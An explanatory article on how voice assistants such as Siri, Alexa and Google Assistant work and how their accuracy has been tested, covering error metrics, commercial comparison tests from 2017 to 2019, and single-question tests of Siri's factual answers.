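# Voice assistants and the Turing test: what Siri and Alexa were said to do, what tests found, and what conversation tests measure

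## How voice assistants work and how their errors are counted

A voice assistant is software on a phone or speaker that answers spoken requests or acts on them. The best known are Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant. Many of the requests people make are constrained queries, which have a fixed form and one correct result that anyone can check. For example, "Who won Super Bowl 13?" has one correct answer, and "Turn off the kitchen light" calls for one action.

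The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950. A judge converses with a hidden machine and must decide whether it is human. The machine passes if the judge decides that it is, whether or not its answers are correct.

Makers advertise voice assistants both for the tasks they can do and for how well they converse. Amazon (2025) lists the lights its newest Alexa can control and the restaurants it can book, and also writes that talking to it feels "more like engaging with an insightful friend". An assistant could do well at one and badly at the other, and telling which is the case requires some knowledge of how the software works and what the published error figures measure.

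### The products since 2011

Apple released Siri in 2011, Amazon launched Alexa in 2014, and Google Assistant followed in 2016. According to the machine transcript of an Amazon conference talk in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Alexa began with 13 skills, Amazon's word for the separate things the assistant can do. Amazon had written them all, and they worked only in the United States. Outside developers could soon add their own. All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), an essay from inside Amazon, describes this as the main difference from Siri. *Just ASK*, by Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2017), counted more than 25,000 skills by November 2017.

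Since 2025 all three companies have moved to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Amazon announced Alexa+ on February 26, 2025 and began releasing it slowly in March (Consumer Reports, 2025). By July 2026 it was available to every customer in the United States and Canada, and in early access in eight more countries. Google's *Gemini for Home* introduced a replacement for Google Assistant on the company's speakers and displays. The first early-access users in the United States got it on October 28, 2025 (Android Authority, 2025). In August 2026 Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* still described it as an early-access product in selected countries.

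Apple released its language-model assistant after Amazon and Google. It presented Siri AI on June 8, 2026 (Apple, 2026), and released it to the public with iOS 27 on September 14 (Engadget, *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14*, 2026). Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, puts the delay at two years, counting from promises Apple made in 2024. Alexa+, Gemini for Home and Siri AI are all language-model assistants, and they make different kinds of mistakes from the software they replace.

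### A timer in the older design

A small program on the speaker listens only for the wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". Once it detects the wake word, the device passes the sound that follows to a speech recognizer, which turns it into text. A language-understanding program then matches the text to an intent, a label for what the user wants, and fills in the slots, the details that the intent needs. For the request "set a timer for ten minutes", the intent might be SetTimer and the slot a duration of ten minutes.

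Kumar and colleagues, who built this layer of Alexa for outside developers, compare an intent to a function in a computer program and slots to the function's parameters. The assistant can therefore pass the intent and slots to prewritten code, which starts a 600-second countdown. The code also returns a sentence such as "Ten minutes, starting now", which a speech synthesizer reads aloud.

Alexa's matching step had two parts, a deterministic matcher and a statistical model. Developers supplied sample sentences with gaps, called slots, such as "what will the horoscope for {Sign} be on {Date}" for a horoscope skill. Alexa turned these samples into the deterministic matcher, which always gave the same output for the same input and was guaranteed to recognize every sentence on the developer's list. The statistical model handled sentences that weren't on the list. If the user left out a slot, a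 stock dialogue could ask for it, for example by responding to "set a timer" with "For how long?"

In this design, the recognized text almost entirely determines the result. "Set a timer for ten minutes" maps to the same intent every time unless the company changes the software. Most of the remaining variation comes from the sound, because the recognizer can produce different text when the same command is spoken across a noisy kitchen. The design is also rigid. According to All Things Distributed, developers had to anticipate exact phrases, and users had to memorize patterns of the form "Alexa, ask [skill name] to [do something]".

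*Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) examines how a working assistant of this type fails. The study followed a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries, with more than 500 users over six months. When the program's confidence in its best-matching intent fell below a threshold, the watch gave a generic reply and took no action. This happened on about 6 to 7% of requests. The researchers removed duplicates and sorted the remaining 3,030 utterances by hand. In 71% of them, nobody had meant to address the watch, which had picked up other sound such as a television or a conversation with someone else. Another 24% were clear requests for something the watch could do. Some errors came from the audio, as when the microphone cut off too soon. Others came from the transcription, as when "Tassen" (cups) became "Tasten"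 (buttons), or from the matching, as when a speaker changed their mind halfway through a sentence.

The user can at least see a refusal of this kind and try again. The 6 to 7% figure excludes every request that the program confidently matched to the wrong intent, so it is not an estimate of the total error rate.

### The same timer with a language model

A language-model assistant usually keeps the wake word and the speech recognizer, though speech-to-speech systems can take in and produce speech without converting it to text in between. For the matching step, the software instead puts the user's words in a prompt with standing instructions, a list of available functions and some facts about the household. The model must then write a function call, such as `create_timer(duration="10 minutes")`, which ordinary code runs.

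In the talk that Kazuya transcribed, the Amazon engineer Luu Tran described the steps Alexa+ takes to call a function. Amazon sorts functions and instructions into groups it calls experts, such as one for reminders and another for music. The model first selects an expert, then one of that expert's functions, then the parameters, and then the value of each parameter. Tran said the first choice is probably the hardest and most important, because the later steps can hardly recover from a wrong one. He also said that errors compound. If a call needs four correct choices and each is right 99% of the time, the call is right about 96% of the time.

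Language models let home users phrase commands more freely. Because a model has been trained on enormous amounts of ordinary writing, including many ways of asking for the same thing, "give me ten minutes for the pasta" can produce the same call as the textbook command, even if no developer listed that phrase. Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home* (2024), published when the open-source home-automation project opened its assistant to such models, likewise said users could stop worrying about the exact command sentence, combine several commands and refer back to earlier ones. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, calls the older assistants "template matchers" in *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025), an article from The Verge reposted by Digitpatrox. They detect a keyword and then check for one to three more words. A language model has to compose the whole call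 in correct syntax, which Riedl thinks gives it another place to make mistakes.

The same request can also now produce different results on different days. A language model writes text one fragment at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software commonly picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a user asks for a timer and the model gives the timer function a 97% probability and the reminder function 3%, the assistant will choose the reminder function about once in 33 tries.

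Engineers can remove the random draw by always taking the likeliest fragment, a setting called temperature zero. The option with a 97% probability is then chosen every time, but so is a wrong function with a 51% probability. An occasional error therefore happens either every time or never, depending on whether the wrong option is the likeliest. Repeated runs can still differ in practice. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, mention small numerical differences in how computers carry out the calculation. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a study of models that operate computer programs, adds changes in the surroundings, ambiguous instructions and differences in the plan a model adopts from run to run, and treats each as a separate cause to measure.

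A home assistant's prompt contains more than the user's request, and the added material affects accuracy. Tran's team found that the model needed a list of the household's lights to turn on the right one, but the same list made it less accurate when the user asked for music. Worked examples helped at first, but the engineers added so many while fixing bugs that accuracy fell, and they had to remove a lot of them. A model often does better if it writes out its reasoning first, but this takes time and people expect lights to come on at once, so Amazon turned off written reasoning in the released product. The team also deliberately restored some unpredictability, because Alexa+ had started to sound robotic after being tuned for reliability and speed.

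How often such a system gets a household command right depends heavily on the model. In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models inside Wactorz, an open-source home-automation system, using the device lists of a real household and a real office. On 116 device-control requests, accuracy ranged from 33.6% for the smallest model to 99.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, which got one wrong. Dhruv Jain, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, had told The Verge in 2025 that language models would never match the accuracy of the older template matchers at this work. Claude Sonnet 5's score leaves little room for a template matcher to do better, but the test didn't include one for comparison. The requests were also typed rather than spoken, and each model tried each request only once.

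Trials on the running system found stranger mistakes. When Claude Sonnet 5 handled every step, the command "in two minutes turn off the livingroom lights" had no effect because the model classified it as conversation. Smaller models handled the same sentence correctly. Asked to turn on the living-room lights when the door opened, the all-Sonnet version turned on every light in the house, while the versions with smaller models replied that there was no door sensor.

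### Mixing the two designs

None of the three companies sends every request through one model. Amazon uses conventional machine-learning programs alongside its language models, and Tran gave "Alexa, stop" as an example of a request that needs no language model. For harder requests, Alexa+ can start a fast, less accurate model and a slower, more accurate one at the same time. If they disagree, the software discards the fast answer. This works only for steps that are harmless or that the software can undo, because acting on the fast answer could, for example, turn on the wrong light before the slower model finishes.

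As of December 2025, Google used a tightly constrained system, Gemini for Home, for everyday commands and a freer one, Gemini Live, for conversation. In Apple's Siri AI, a component called the system orchestrator coordinates requests. It can draw on the Spotlight index for data from apps such as Mail and Calendar, and on the App Toolbox, which according to MacRumors identifies app functions that might help with a request. Apple also divides the work among several models and reserves its most capable server model for what it calls "agentic tool use and complex reasoning".

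Research gives this division of labor some support. *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025), on customer-service assistants, describes large models that mixed up dates or names when a conversation mentioned several, while a conventional program with an explicit record of each detail kept them separate. The paper points to hybrids that pair a model with a database or external memory. Schneider and colleagues tested how well both kinds of program could separate speech meant for the watch from everything else in the smartwatch recordings. The best simple classifier was right 91% of the time and the best language model 89%, and the simple classifiers were several times faster. The language models were small, so the result is weak evidence about the largest ones.

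In Wactorz, Kasnesis and colleagues used small local models for the steps that only label a request or control a device, and kept Claude Sonnet 5 for planning and writing code. This setup was 93.9% accurate on the full set of 280 test cases, compared with 95.4% when Sonnet handled every step, and cost 82% less. When models acted on requests for devices that were not in the building, 76% of the commands they issued named another device that was there, so checking that the named device existed would not have caught these errors.

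### What the error figures count

Word error rate measures the speech recognizer alone. It is the number of wrongly inserted, dropped and substituted words divided by the number of words the person spoke. If someone says "set a timer for ten minutes" and the recognizer writes "set the timer for ten minutes", one of six words is wrong. The word error rate is 17%, but the timer still works. If the recognizer writes "set a timer for two minutes", the rate is also 17%, but the timer goes off eight minutes early. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test of telephone agents for businesses, gives the example of a confirmation code with one wrong character, which makes the code useless even though the transcript scores close to perfect.

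Attempt rate is the share of questions to which an assistant gives any answer. Accuracy is the share it answers correctly, measured against either the questions it attempted or all the questions asked. Suppose an assistant faces 100 questions, answers 80 and gets 72 right. Its attempt rate is 80%, its accuracy on attempted questions is 90%, and its accuracy on all questions is 72%. A rival that answers all 100 and gets 75 right has an accuracy of 75% on both measures, which is much worse than the first assistant on attempted questions but slightly better on all questions. Which assistant is preferable depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be compared with no answer, and that differs between a question about a football score and one about a drug dose.

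Scores for actions can also mislead, because doing nothing is sometimes the right response. The smallest model in the Wactorz test scored 33.6% by returning an empty list of actions for all 116 requests, which was correct for the 39 that named devices that were not there. Another small model scored 56% but acted on 87% of the requests for missing devices. Kasnesis and colleagues also counted a request as failed if the model did something beyond what the user asked, a stricter rule than many tests apply.

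An assistant is consistent if it gives the same result each time it receives the same request, even if that result is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues score a task's consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated runs in which the task succeeds, and average these scores over all tasks to get the system's score. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The researchers treat the handling of reworded requests as a different property, robustness. A system may respond identically to "cancel my subscription" every time and still fail on "end my plan".

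Other measures come from tests that repeat each task. Pass@1 is the share of tasks completed on a single try, which in practice testers average over all the tries they ran. Pass^k is the share of tasks completed on every one of *k* tries. Pass@k is the share completed on at least one of *k* tries, so it reflects a system's best performance. Across the 12 voice systems that Bogavelli and colleagues tested, the median gap between pass@k and pass^k on accuracy was 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

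Pass^k separates two kinds of error that an average combines. A fixed error happens every time, such as when the assistant has the wrong year for an event or never recognizes the name of one lamp. A random error happens only sometimes, so distinguishing the two requires asking the same question more than once. Repeating a request resolves many random errors but no fixed ones. But users can learn a fixed error within days and work around it, and engineers can reproduce and repair it, whereas a random error may occur at any time and not recur when someone investigates.

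### The arithmetic of repetition

A voice assistant with a high success rate can still fail several times a month. Someone who gives ten commands a day gives about 300 in thirty days. Three of those fail if the success rate is 99%, and fifteen fail, or one every other day, if it is 95%.

If a voice assistant has a 95% chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that it succeeds ten times in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%. At 99% per try, the chance is about 90%. Real failures may not be independent, since they can cluster when, for instance, a network is down or a company ships a bad update.

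The average also doesn't show how failures are spread over commands. If half of all commands always work and the other half work 90% of the time, the average is still 95%. If a command is picked at random and given ten times, there is a 50% chance that it is one that always works. If it isn't, the chance that it works all ten times is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. The overall chance of ten successes is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35, or about 67%. In the extreme case, where 95 commands in 100 always work and the other five never do, that chance rises to 95%.

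| How the failures are spread | Average success (pass@1) | One command works ten times running (pass^10) | It works at least once in ten (pass@10) | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every command works 95% of the time | 95% | 60% | over 99.9% | 0.81 |
| Half always work, half work 90% of the time | 95% | 67% | over 99.9% | 0.82 |
| 95 in 100 always work, 5 in 100 never do | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.00 |

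If tries are independent, an average success rate of 95% is therefore consistent with a pass^10 anywhere between 60% and 95%. The difference matters for commands people repeat daily in the same words, such as setting a morning alarm or starting a coffee routine. If ten commands are instead drawn at random from a large set, the chance that all ten work is 60% in every row of the table, because each draw has the same 5% chance of failing.

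The same arithmetic limits what a short trial can prove. A command that works 95% of the time has a 60% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so ten successes are weak evidence that it always works. It takes 59 successes in a row to rule out a true success rate of 95% or lower by the usual statistical standard, which requires that such a run have less than a one in twenty chance of happening at that rate. Ruling out 99% or lower by the same standard takes 299 successes in a row.

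## Tests that put the same questions to several assistants

The best-known comparisons of the older voice assistants used many different questions rather than repeating a few. Two firms ran such tests between 2017 and 2019, when Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant still matched requests to intents. The three companies have since rebuilt these products, so the scores are out of date. The methods are still relevant because anyone who tests a language-model assistant with a list of questions also has to decide what to ask and how to mark the replies.

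### How the testers worked

Loup Ventures, a venture-capital firm, asked each assistant 800 questions. Stone Temple, a marketing agency that later became part of Perficient, asked each about 5,000. Each firm compiled its own questions and marked the answers itself. According to Strategic Finance's *Speaker Smarts*, Stone Temple's founder, Eric Enge, devised and ran the agency's test. He is an expert in search engine optimization, which means getting web pages to rank well in search results.

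Loup marked separately whether the assistant understood each question and whether it responded correctly. Stone Temple used more categories, the highest being "fully and correctly answered". Under the rules in Perficient's *Rating the Smarts of the Digital Personal Assistants in 2018* (2018), an assistant that responded to "How old is Abraham Lincoln?" with his date of birth did not earn that mark, because the user would still have to work out the answer. A joke or a partly correct reply did not earn it either.

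Neither firm's reports describe the voices that read out the questions, the noise in the room or the number of people who marked the replies, and neither firm mentions asking any question twice. The lack of repetition does little harm to the overall score, because chance failures and chance successes roughly cancel over hundreds of questions. The total is therefore a fair estimate of pass@1, the average success rate on a single try. But the result for any one question might change on the next try, and a test like this can't produce a figure for pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all of k tries.

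### Loup Ventures' 800 questions

Loup sorted its questions into five categories, listed here with typical examples: local (finding the nearest coffee shop), commerce (ordering more paper towels), navigation (finding a bus route uptown), information (naming the Minnesota Twins' opponent that night) and command (setting a reminder to call someone at 2 pm). Most of these examples are constrained queries, but some of Loup's questions had no single right answer, so the marker had to use judgment.

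The firm tested assistants on phones in July 2018 and again in the summer of 2019. The 2018 figures below come from MacRumors' *Siri on iOS Answered 78.5% of Queries Correctly in Latest Test* and the 2019 figures from VentureBeat (2019). Each figure is a share of all the questions asked, including any the assistant did not attempt.

| Loup's phone tests | Google Assistant | Siri | Alexa |
|---|---|---|---|
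| All 800 questions, 2018 | 85.5% | 78.5% | 61.4% |
| All 800 questions, 2019 | 92.9% | 83.1% | 79.8% |
| Information, 2019 | 96% | 76% | 93% |
| Commerce, 2019 | 92% | 68% | 71% |
| Commands, 2019 | 86% | 93% | 69% |

The assistants understood nearly every question. According to Loup Ventures' 2019 count, quoted by NDTV, Google Assistant understood all 800 questions, Alexa misunderstood one and Siri misunderstood two. Siri's score means that it got about 135 questions wrong, so it had understood at least 133 of the questions it failed. Loup Ventures' *Annual Digital Assistant IQ Test* attributed nearly every misunderstanding in the 2018 round to a proper noun, often the name of a local town or restaurant.

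"Understood" may have meant little more than a correct transcript, though. The 2018 phone report from Loup (later renamed Deepwater) defines the mark as understanding "what was being asked", but the firm's smart-speaker report from that December, the *Annual Smart Speaker IQ Test*, defines it as understanding "what was said". The difference matters in one of the speaker report's examples. When the testers asked how much a manicure would cost, Alexa recognized the word "manicure" but offered to sell them a $59 electric manicure kit instead of answering the question. Google Assistant replied that a basic manicure costs about $20 on average.

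The scores also depend on the device. Loup tested Alexa through an iPhone app, which according to NDTV could not send text messages or emails or start a phone call. Siri and Google Assistant were part of their phones' operating systems and could do all three. Some of Alexa's failures on commands were therefore due to the app's limited permissions. On Amazon's Echo speaker, Alexa got 73% of a similar list right in December 2018, against 61.4% in the phone app five months earlier. Siri, by contrast, was more limited on a speaker, Apple's HomePod, where it answered many questions with "I can't get the answer to that on HomePod".

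### Did Siri beat Alexa?

In 2019 Siri finished 3.3 points ahead of Alexa. The 800 questions are a small sample of what people might ask, and another 800 of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores. The usual measure of this chance variation is the standard error, which for a share *p* of *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It comes to 1.3 points for Siri and 1.4 for Alexa.

If the Siri and Alexa scores came from independent samples, the standard error of the gap between them would be √(1.3² + 1.4²), or about 1.9 points. Siri's lead over Alexa was only 1.7 times that. The 95% confidence interval runs from Alexa being about half a point ahead to Siri being about 7 points ahead, so on this calculation the test didn't show which was better. Google Assistant's 9.8-point lead over Siri is much more certain, since it was about six times its standard error.

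But the samples were not independent, since both assistants answered the same questions. The proper method is a paired test, such as McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one assistant got right and the other got wrong. Siri got about 665 questions right and Alexa about 638, a difference of 27. Let *b* be the number that only Siri got right and *c* the number that only Alexa got right. Then *b* − *c* is 27, and the gap measured in standard errors is 27/√(*b* + *c*).

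Whether Siri's lead over Alexa could be due to chance depends on how many questions only one of them got right. If Siri got everything right that Alexa did, plus 27 more, that number is 27. The lead is then 27/√27, or 5.2 standard errors, and Siri was clearly better on questions like these. If they never missed the same question, the number is 297 and the lead is only 1.6 standard errors. The lead passes the usual threshold of 1.96 if the number is below about 190. Finding that number requires the result for each question, not just the totals and category scores.

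Even a clear result would hold only for Loup's mix of questions. Alexa was 17 points ahead of Siri on information, and Siri was 24 points ahead on commands. In a test with equal numbers of questions from only those two categories, Siri would win by 84.5% to 81%. Alexa would win if information questions made up more than about 59% of the list. The standard error doesn't capture this, because it is calculated as if the questions were a random sample of what people really ask, but Loup wrote its list by hand.

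### Stone Temple's 5,000 questions

Stone Temple asked only for information, not for actions such as booking a table. In its 2018 round, it put 4,942 questions to Siri, Alexa, Microsoft's Cortana and Google Assistant, testing Google Assistant on both a phone and a speaker. The agency reported the attempt rate separately from the accuracy on attempted questions, so readers can see how often each assistant declined to answer.

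Headlines about accuracy left out most of the difference between the products, which was in how many questions each one tried to answer. Statista's *Smart Assistants Are Getting Smarter* reports that Google Assistant on a phone attempted 77.2% of the questions and got just over 95% of those right, while Siri attempted 40% and got 80% of those right. Google Assistant therefore answered about 73% of all the questions correctly, and Siri 32%.

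| Stone Temple's 2018 test | Attempted | Right, of those attempted | Right, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant on a phone | 77% | 95% | 73% |
| Cortana | 64.5% | 92% | 59% |
| Siri | 40% | 80% | 32% |

Google Assistant answered correctly more than twice as often as Siri across all questions, although its score was only 15 points higher on the questions each assistant attempted.

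An assistant's accuracy on the questions it attempts can also fall while its share of all questions answered correctly rises. Alexa's attempt rate rose from 19.8% in 2017 to 53.0% in 2018, while its accuracy on attempted questions slipped a little. In 2017 it can't have answered more than 19.8% of all questions correctly, even if every answer it gave was right. Nield's *Google Assistant is the smartest assistant, according to a new study* reports that Alexa's 2018 accuracy was higher than Siri's 80%, so it answered more than 42% of all questions correctly, at least twice its 2017 share.

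Stone Temple's accuracy figure also leaves out some wrong answers that a user would have heard. If an assistant misheard a question and answered a different one, the agency counted this as a language failure, not an attempt. That is reasonable for a test of knowledge, but it means the 95% and the 80% both exclude answers to misheard questions.

In both 2018 and 2019 the agency concluded that practically all the errors were obvious and that none would seriously mislead anyone. It had looked for errors like an assistant saying that an inch is 2.7 centimeters (it is 2.54), an invented example, and found none. This conclusion rests on the judgment of testers who knew the right answers, and one of the errors they printed is less obvious than they suggest. In October 2019 they asked when the Boston Bruins had last won the Stanley Cup, ice hockey's main trophy. Siri described a game the Bruins had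 won and added that the series was tied at three games each. St. Louis had won the series in June, but a user who didn't follow hockey might not have known that.

### Why the two firms disagreed in 2019

In 2019, Loup found that every assistant had improved, while Perficient, which had taken over Stone Temple's test, found that every assistant from its previous round had become less accurate. Perficient's *Rating the Smarts of the Digital Personal Assistants in 2019* (2019) reported that Siri's accuracy had fallen by about 12% and suggested that the technology might be near its peak.

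The results conflict partly because Loup divided right answers by all questions, while Perficient divided them by attempted questions. Suppose an assistant attempts 50 of 100 questions and gets 45 right, then attempts 70 the next year and gets 59 right. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 84% by Perficient's measure but rises from 45% to 59% by Loup's. Search Engine Land's *Voice assistant study* proposed this explanation for Cortana, whose accuracy fell the most as it attempted more questions. It could also apply to Alexa and Google's speaker, which both attempted more than the year before.

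That explanation doesn't work for Siri, whose attempt rate stayed the same. Whether "about 12%" means 12 points or 12% of the earlier figure, the share of all questions that Siri answered correctly fell from roughly 32% to 27 or 28%. Google Assistant on a phone attempted slightly fewer questions and got a smaller share of them right. For these two assistants, the firms did find opposite trends.

The type of question explains some of that difference. Loup's list included commands and directions, which Perficient didn't test. The fairest comparison is with Loup's information category, where Siri rose from 70% to 76%. But if Loup divided its 800 questions evenly among its categories, only about 160 were in that one each year. The standard error of the change is then about 5 points, so a 6-point rise could easily be chance. Perficient's figure for Siri is based on about 2,000 attempted answers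 a year, and the standard error of the change is about 1.4 points, so sampling error can't account for the fall.

The questions also changed. Loup revised its list before the July 2018 round, and again before the speaker test that December, to keep up with what assistants could do. It acknowledged that the revisions had lowered some navigation and commerce scores. NDTV quotes the firm as saying it adjusted the 2019 phone questions toward shorter queries that suit a screen. A change in scores from one Loup round to the next therefore reflects changes in both the assistant and the test, and nobody outside the firm can separate them. Perficient's list grew from 4,942 questions to 4,999.

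Alexa very probably improved, because its 18-point rise in Loup's test is too large to be due to chance and agrees with Perficient's finding that it was attempting more questions. On factual questions to Siri, Perficient's evidence is stronger than Loup's and indicates a decline. The wider conclusion that the technology was near its peak did not follow from the data, because an assistant's accuracy on the questions it attempts can fall when it attempts harder ones.

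### Who chose the questions, and why

A third test from the same period shows how much the results depend on the questions. Cognilytica, an AI research and advisory firm, asked questions that require some reasoning, such as whether to put a wool sweater in the dryer. It also told the assistants that Paul tried to call George on the phone but wasn't successful, and asked who wasn't successful. According to TechTarget's *Full benefits of voice assistant tech yet to be realized*, Alexa gave an adequate response to 34.7% of the questions in 2019, Google's assistant to 34.0%, Microsoft's to 31.9% and Siri to 24.3%.

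In the same year, Google Assistant scored 92.9% on Loup's list and 34.0% on Cognilytica's. Alexa came last of three assistants on Loup's list and first of four on Cognilytica's, where it beat Google Assistant by one question. Each score measures accuracy on the requests that one firm thought worth asking, not the product's overall accuracy.

The firms chose their questions for commercial reasons. Forrester's *Voice Assistants Cannot Answer All Your Questions* describes 180 questions from the industries most relevant to Forrester's clients, such as "What's the best waterproof mascara?" The four assistants answered only 35% of them satisfactorily. Marketers would want to know that, but the mascara question has no checkable answer, and refusing to name a brand is hardly an error in the way a wrong date is.

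Enge disclosed in the report that his agency had built an Alexa skill and a Google Assistant app. His profession is getting web pages found, and his test asked only questions a web page can answer. It also counted how often each assistant read out text from someone else's site. This design favored Google, which already had a search engine to draw on. Loup disclosed with its results that it writes about fields in which it invests, including artificial intelligence, and its December 2018 report added that it may earn fees from those investments. Nothing in the results suggests that either firm marked unfairly. Their interests are more likely to have shaped the choice of questions, and the scores for Siri and Alexa show that this choice is enough to decide which assistant wins.

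Cognilytica's analysts also asked Alexa one of their questions several times, and its response went from the lowest of their four grades to the highest. The larger tests had no way to detect such a change. TechTarget suggests that Amazon may have sent the failed answer to its staff, who corrected it. If so, even the older software could change its answer during a test, and a score may have been out of date by the time it was published.

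### One question, sixty times over

In January 2025 the blogger Paul Kafasis instead tested every case of a single kind of question. He had asked Siri who won Super Bowl XIII, a championship game of American professional football, and it named the Philadelphia Eagles, who had not played in that game. He then asked his iPhone who won each Super Bowl from 1 to 60, which took just under ten minutes. *Not So Super, Apple*, published on One Foot Tsunami, includes a screenshot of every reply and a spreadsheet comparing Siri's answers with the true winners.

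Teams had played 58 of the 60 games by then. Siri named the right winner for 20 of them, or 34%, and wrongly credited the Eagles with 33 wins. Kafasis put the longest run of wrong answers at 15, but the range he gives, from Super Bowl XVII to XXXII, contains 16 games. Siri also got Super Bowl XV wrong, and for XVI it offered to search the web or ask ChatGPT instead of answering, so it went 18 games in a row without naming the right winner.

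Kafasis marked generously. One of the 20 correct answers was luck, because Siri displayed a text about Super Bowl IX when asked about Super Bowl X, and the same team had won both. Another called the Oakland Raiders the Las Vegas Raiders, a name they took when they moved four decades later. Without those two, the score is 18 of 58, or 31%. When Kafasis accepted the offer to use ChatGPT for Super Bowl XVI, it correctly named the San Francisco 49ers. Added to the original 20, that answer would make the score 21 of 58, or 36%, so the result is about one in three under any of these rules.

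A program that ignored the game number and always named the same team would have scored at most 6 in 58, or 10%, by choosing the Pittsburgh Steelers or the New England Patriots, who had each won six times. A program that always named the Eagles would have scored 1 in 58. Siri did much better than 10%, so it was using the game number at least some of the time.

In the spreadsheet published by One Foot Tsunami, Siri named the Eagles for 34 of the 58 games and was right once, about Super Bowl LII. For another 23 games it named a different team or, in two cases, a person (the coach Bill Belichick and the quarterback Tom Brady), and 19 of those answers (83%) were right. The errors were clustered, with a run of 18 games without a correct answer. If each answer had independently had a 34% chance of being right, a run that long would appear in fewer than one list in a hundred.

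Kafasis also repeated a sample of the questions on the forthcoming iOS 18.3, with the new Apple Intelligence features on, and on an older Mac system with plain Siri. The answers were identical, including the wrong ones. This suggests that the errors came from something all three systems shared, such as a lookup service on Apple's servers, and that Apple Intelligence didn't introduce them.

A mixed list would probably have missed all this. One Super Bowl question among 800 can change the total by at most an eighth of a percentage point. A tester who picked one of the 58 games at random would have had a 34% chance of seeing a correct answer. A tester who picked one of the two latest games, a natural choice, would have seen Siri get it right, with the score on a neatly designed card. Kafasis asked about every game, so his 34% has no sampling error for that form of question. He could also see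 a pattern in the failures, which an engineer needs to find the cause.

The result can't be extended to other questions. Siri might have been much better or much worse at naming Oscar winners. Because he asked each question once, on his main phone, the test also can't show how many of the 20 right answers would have been right again. He used only one wording, too. A commenter on the MacRumors forums reported that Siri failed on "who won Super Bowl XX" but always got it right when asked who won the Super Bowl in 1986, which is the same game. The report is anonymous, and another commenter who tried the test got different results. If it is accurate, Siri had the facts but misinterpreted the number.

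Mantia (2025), in *Siri Will Never Win the Super Bowl*, objected that such questions don't represent how most people use Siri, and that there is no limit to the facts one could ask about. In *Siri Super Bowl Regression* (2025), a post on his blog, the software developer Michael Tsai made a milder version of this complaint, saying he cared far more about failures with music, reminders and timers. Both objections are fair if the purpose is to estimate how often Siri fails in daily life, though the evidence on daily use is mixed. Perficient cited surveys in which asking questions was the most common use of such devices, while Loup called music the most common on smart speakers. Kafasis, who made no claim about the average request, showed that Siri could answer a question about one game correctly, give a wrong answer about the next, and present both as fact. A user who had tried it on last year's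 game would have had no reason to expect the wrong answer.

### The follow-up, and Siri AI

John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, tried some of the same questions on ChatGPT and the search services Google, Kagi and DuckDuckGo. All four got them right, although he checked only a handful. He then made up a harder question, asking who won the 2004 North Dakota high school boys' state basketball championship. The state has two divisions, and St. Mary's Central beat Bismarck High in the one for larger schools.

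In Daring Fireball's *Siri Is Super Dumb and Getting Dumber* (2025), Gruber describes asking this four times on an iPhone where Siri could pass questions to ChatGPT. He got four different answers, all wrong:

- Dickinson, the previous year's champion, whose name appeared in the document Siri cited.
- Bismarck High, over a team it had not played in the final.
- Bismarck High again, this time over St. Mary's, which has the right two teams and the wrong winner.
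- Fargo North over Minot, the result of the 1977 final.

ChatGPT answered correctly when Gruber used it directly. An older version of Siri on his Mac declined to answer and gave him a list of links, the first of which led to a record of past champions. Perficient's scheme would count this response as no attempt and Loup's would count it as a failure, although it was more useful than the newer Siri's answer.

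The errors were random in that the answer changed from one try to the next, whereas the Super Bowl errors had stayed the same across three versions of the software. A score that records only success or failure would not show this difference. On the consistency measure of Rabanser and colleagues, four failures in four tries get a perfect 1, even though all four answers were different. The wrong answers were also much harder to spot than the ones Perficient had called obvious, because they named real North Dakota schools and nobody could tell from the reply alone that it was false.

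Gruber invented his question on the spot, so it can't show how often Siri failed after a hand-off to ChatGPT. Kafasis's one successful hand-off can't show this either. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, also gave inconsistent answers to Gruber's question. It named a school in South Dakota on its first try and the winner of the smaller schools' division on the next three.

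Apple has since replaced this version of Siri with the language-model assistant Siri AI. *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive*, a June 2026 post on the blog Pixel Envy, tested an early preview with five requests from Siri's original 2010 demonstration. Its author had tried the same requests in 2018, and the post reports a clear improvement. Siri AI found an Italian restaurant near the author's office, which the earlier version had never managed. It was less consistent when asked to book a table. On some attempts it only offered to add the dinner to his calendar or call the restaurant, and on others it added the event without asking. The journalist David Pogue tried 125 requests after the public release in September and was impressed, according to Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*. No one appears to have published a rerun of the Super Bowl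 list on Siri AI.

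## Health researchers' audits of spoken answers

Medical researchers tested voice assistants in the same years as Loup and Stone Temple. They usually publish the questions, describe the voices that asked them, and have two people mark the replies separately. Some also judge the answers by a standard from an outside body, such as a medical college. But these audits used far fewer questions than the commercial tests, and their results differ on which assistant is best. Much of the difference comes from what each team counted as a good answer.

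All the audits of Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant described here took place between 2018 and early 2023, before the companies rebuilt these products on language models. eMarketer's *Smart speakers' next growth opportunity is health* cites a 2026 survey in which 34% of smart-speaker owners said they ask health-related questions, up from 26% in 2024.

### Recognizing the name of a drug

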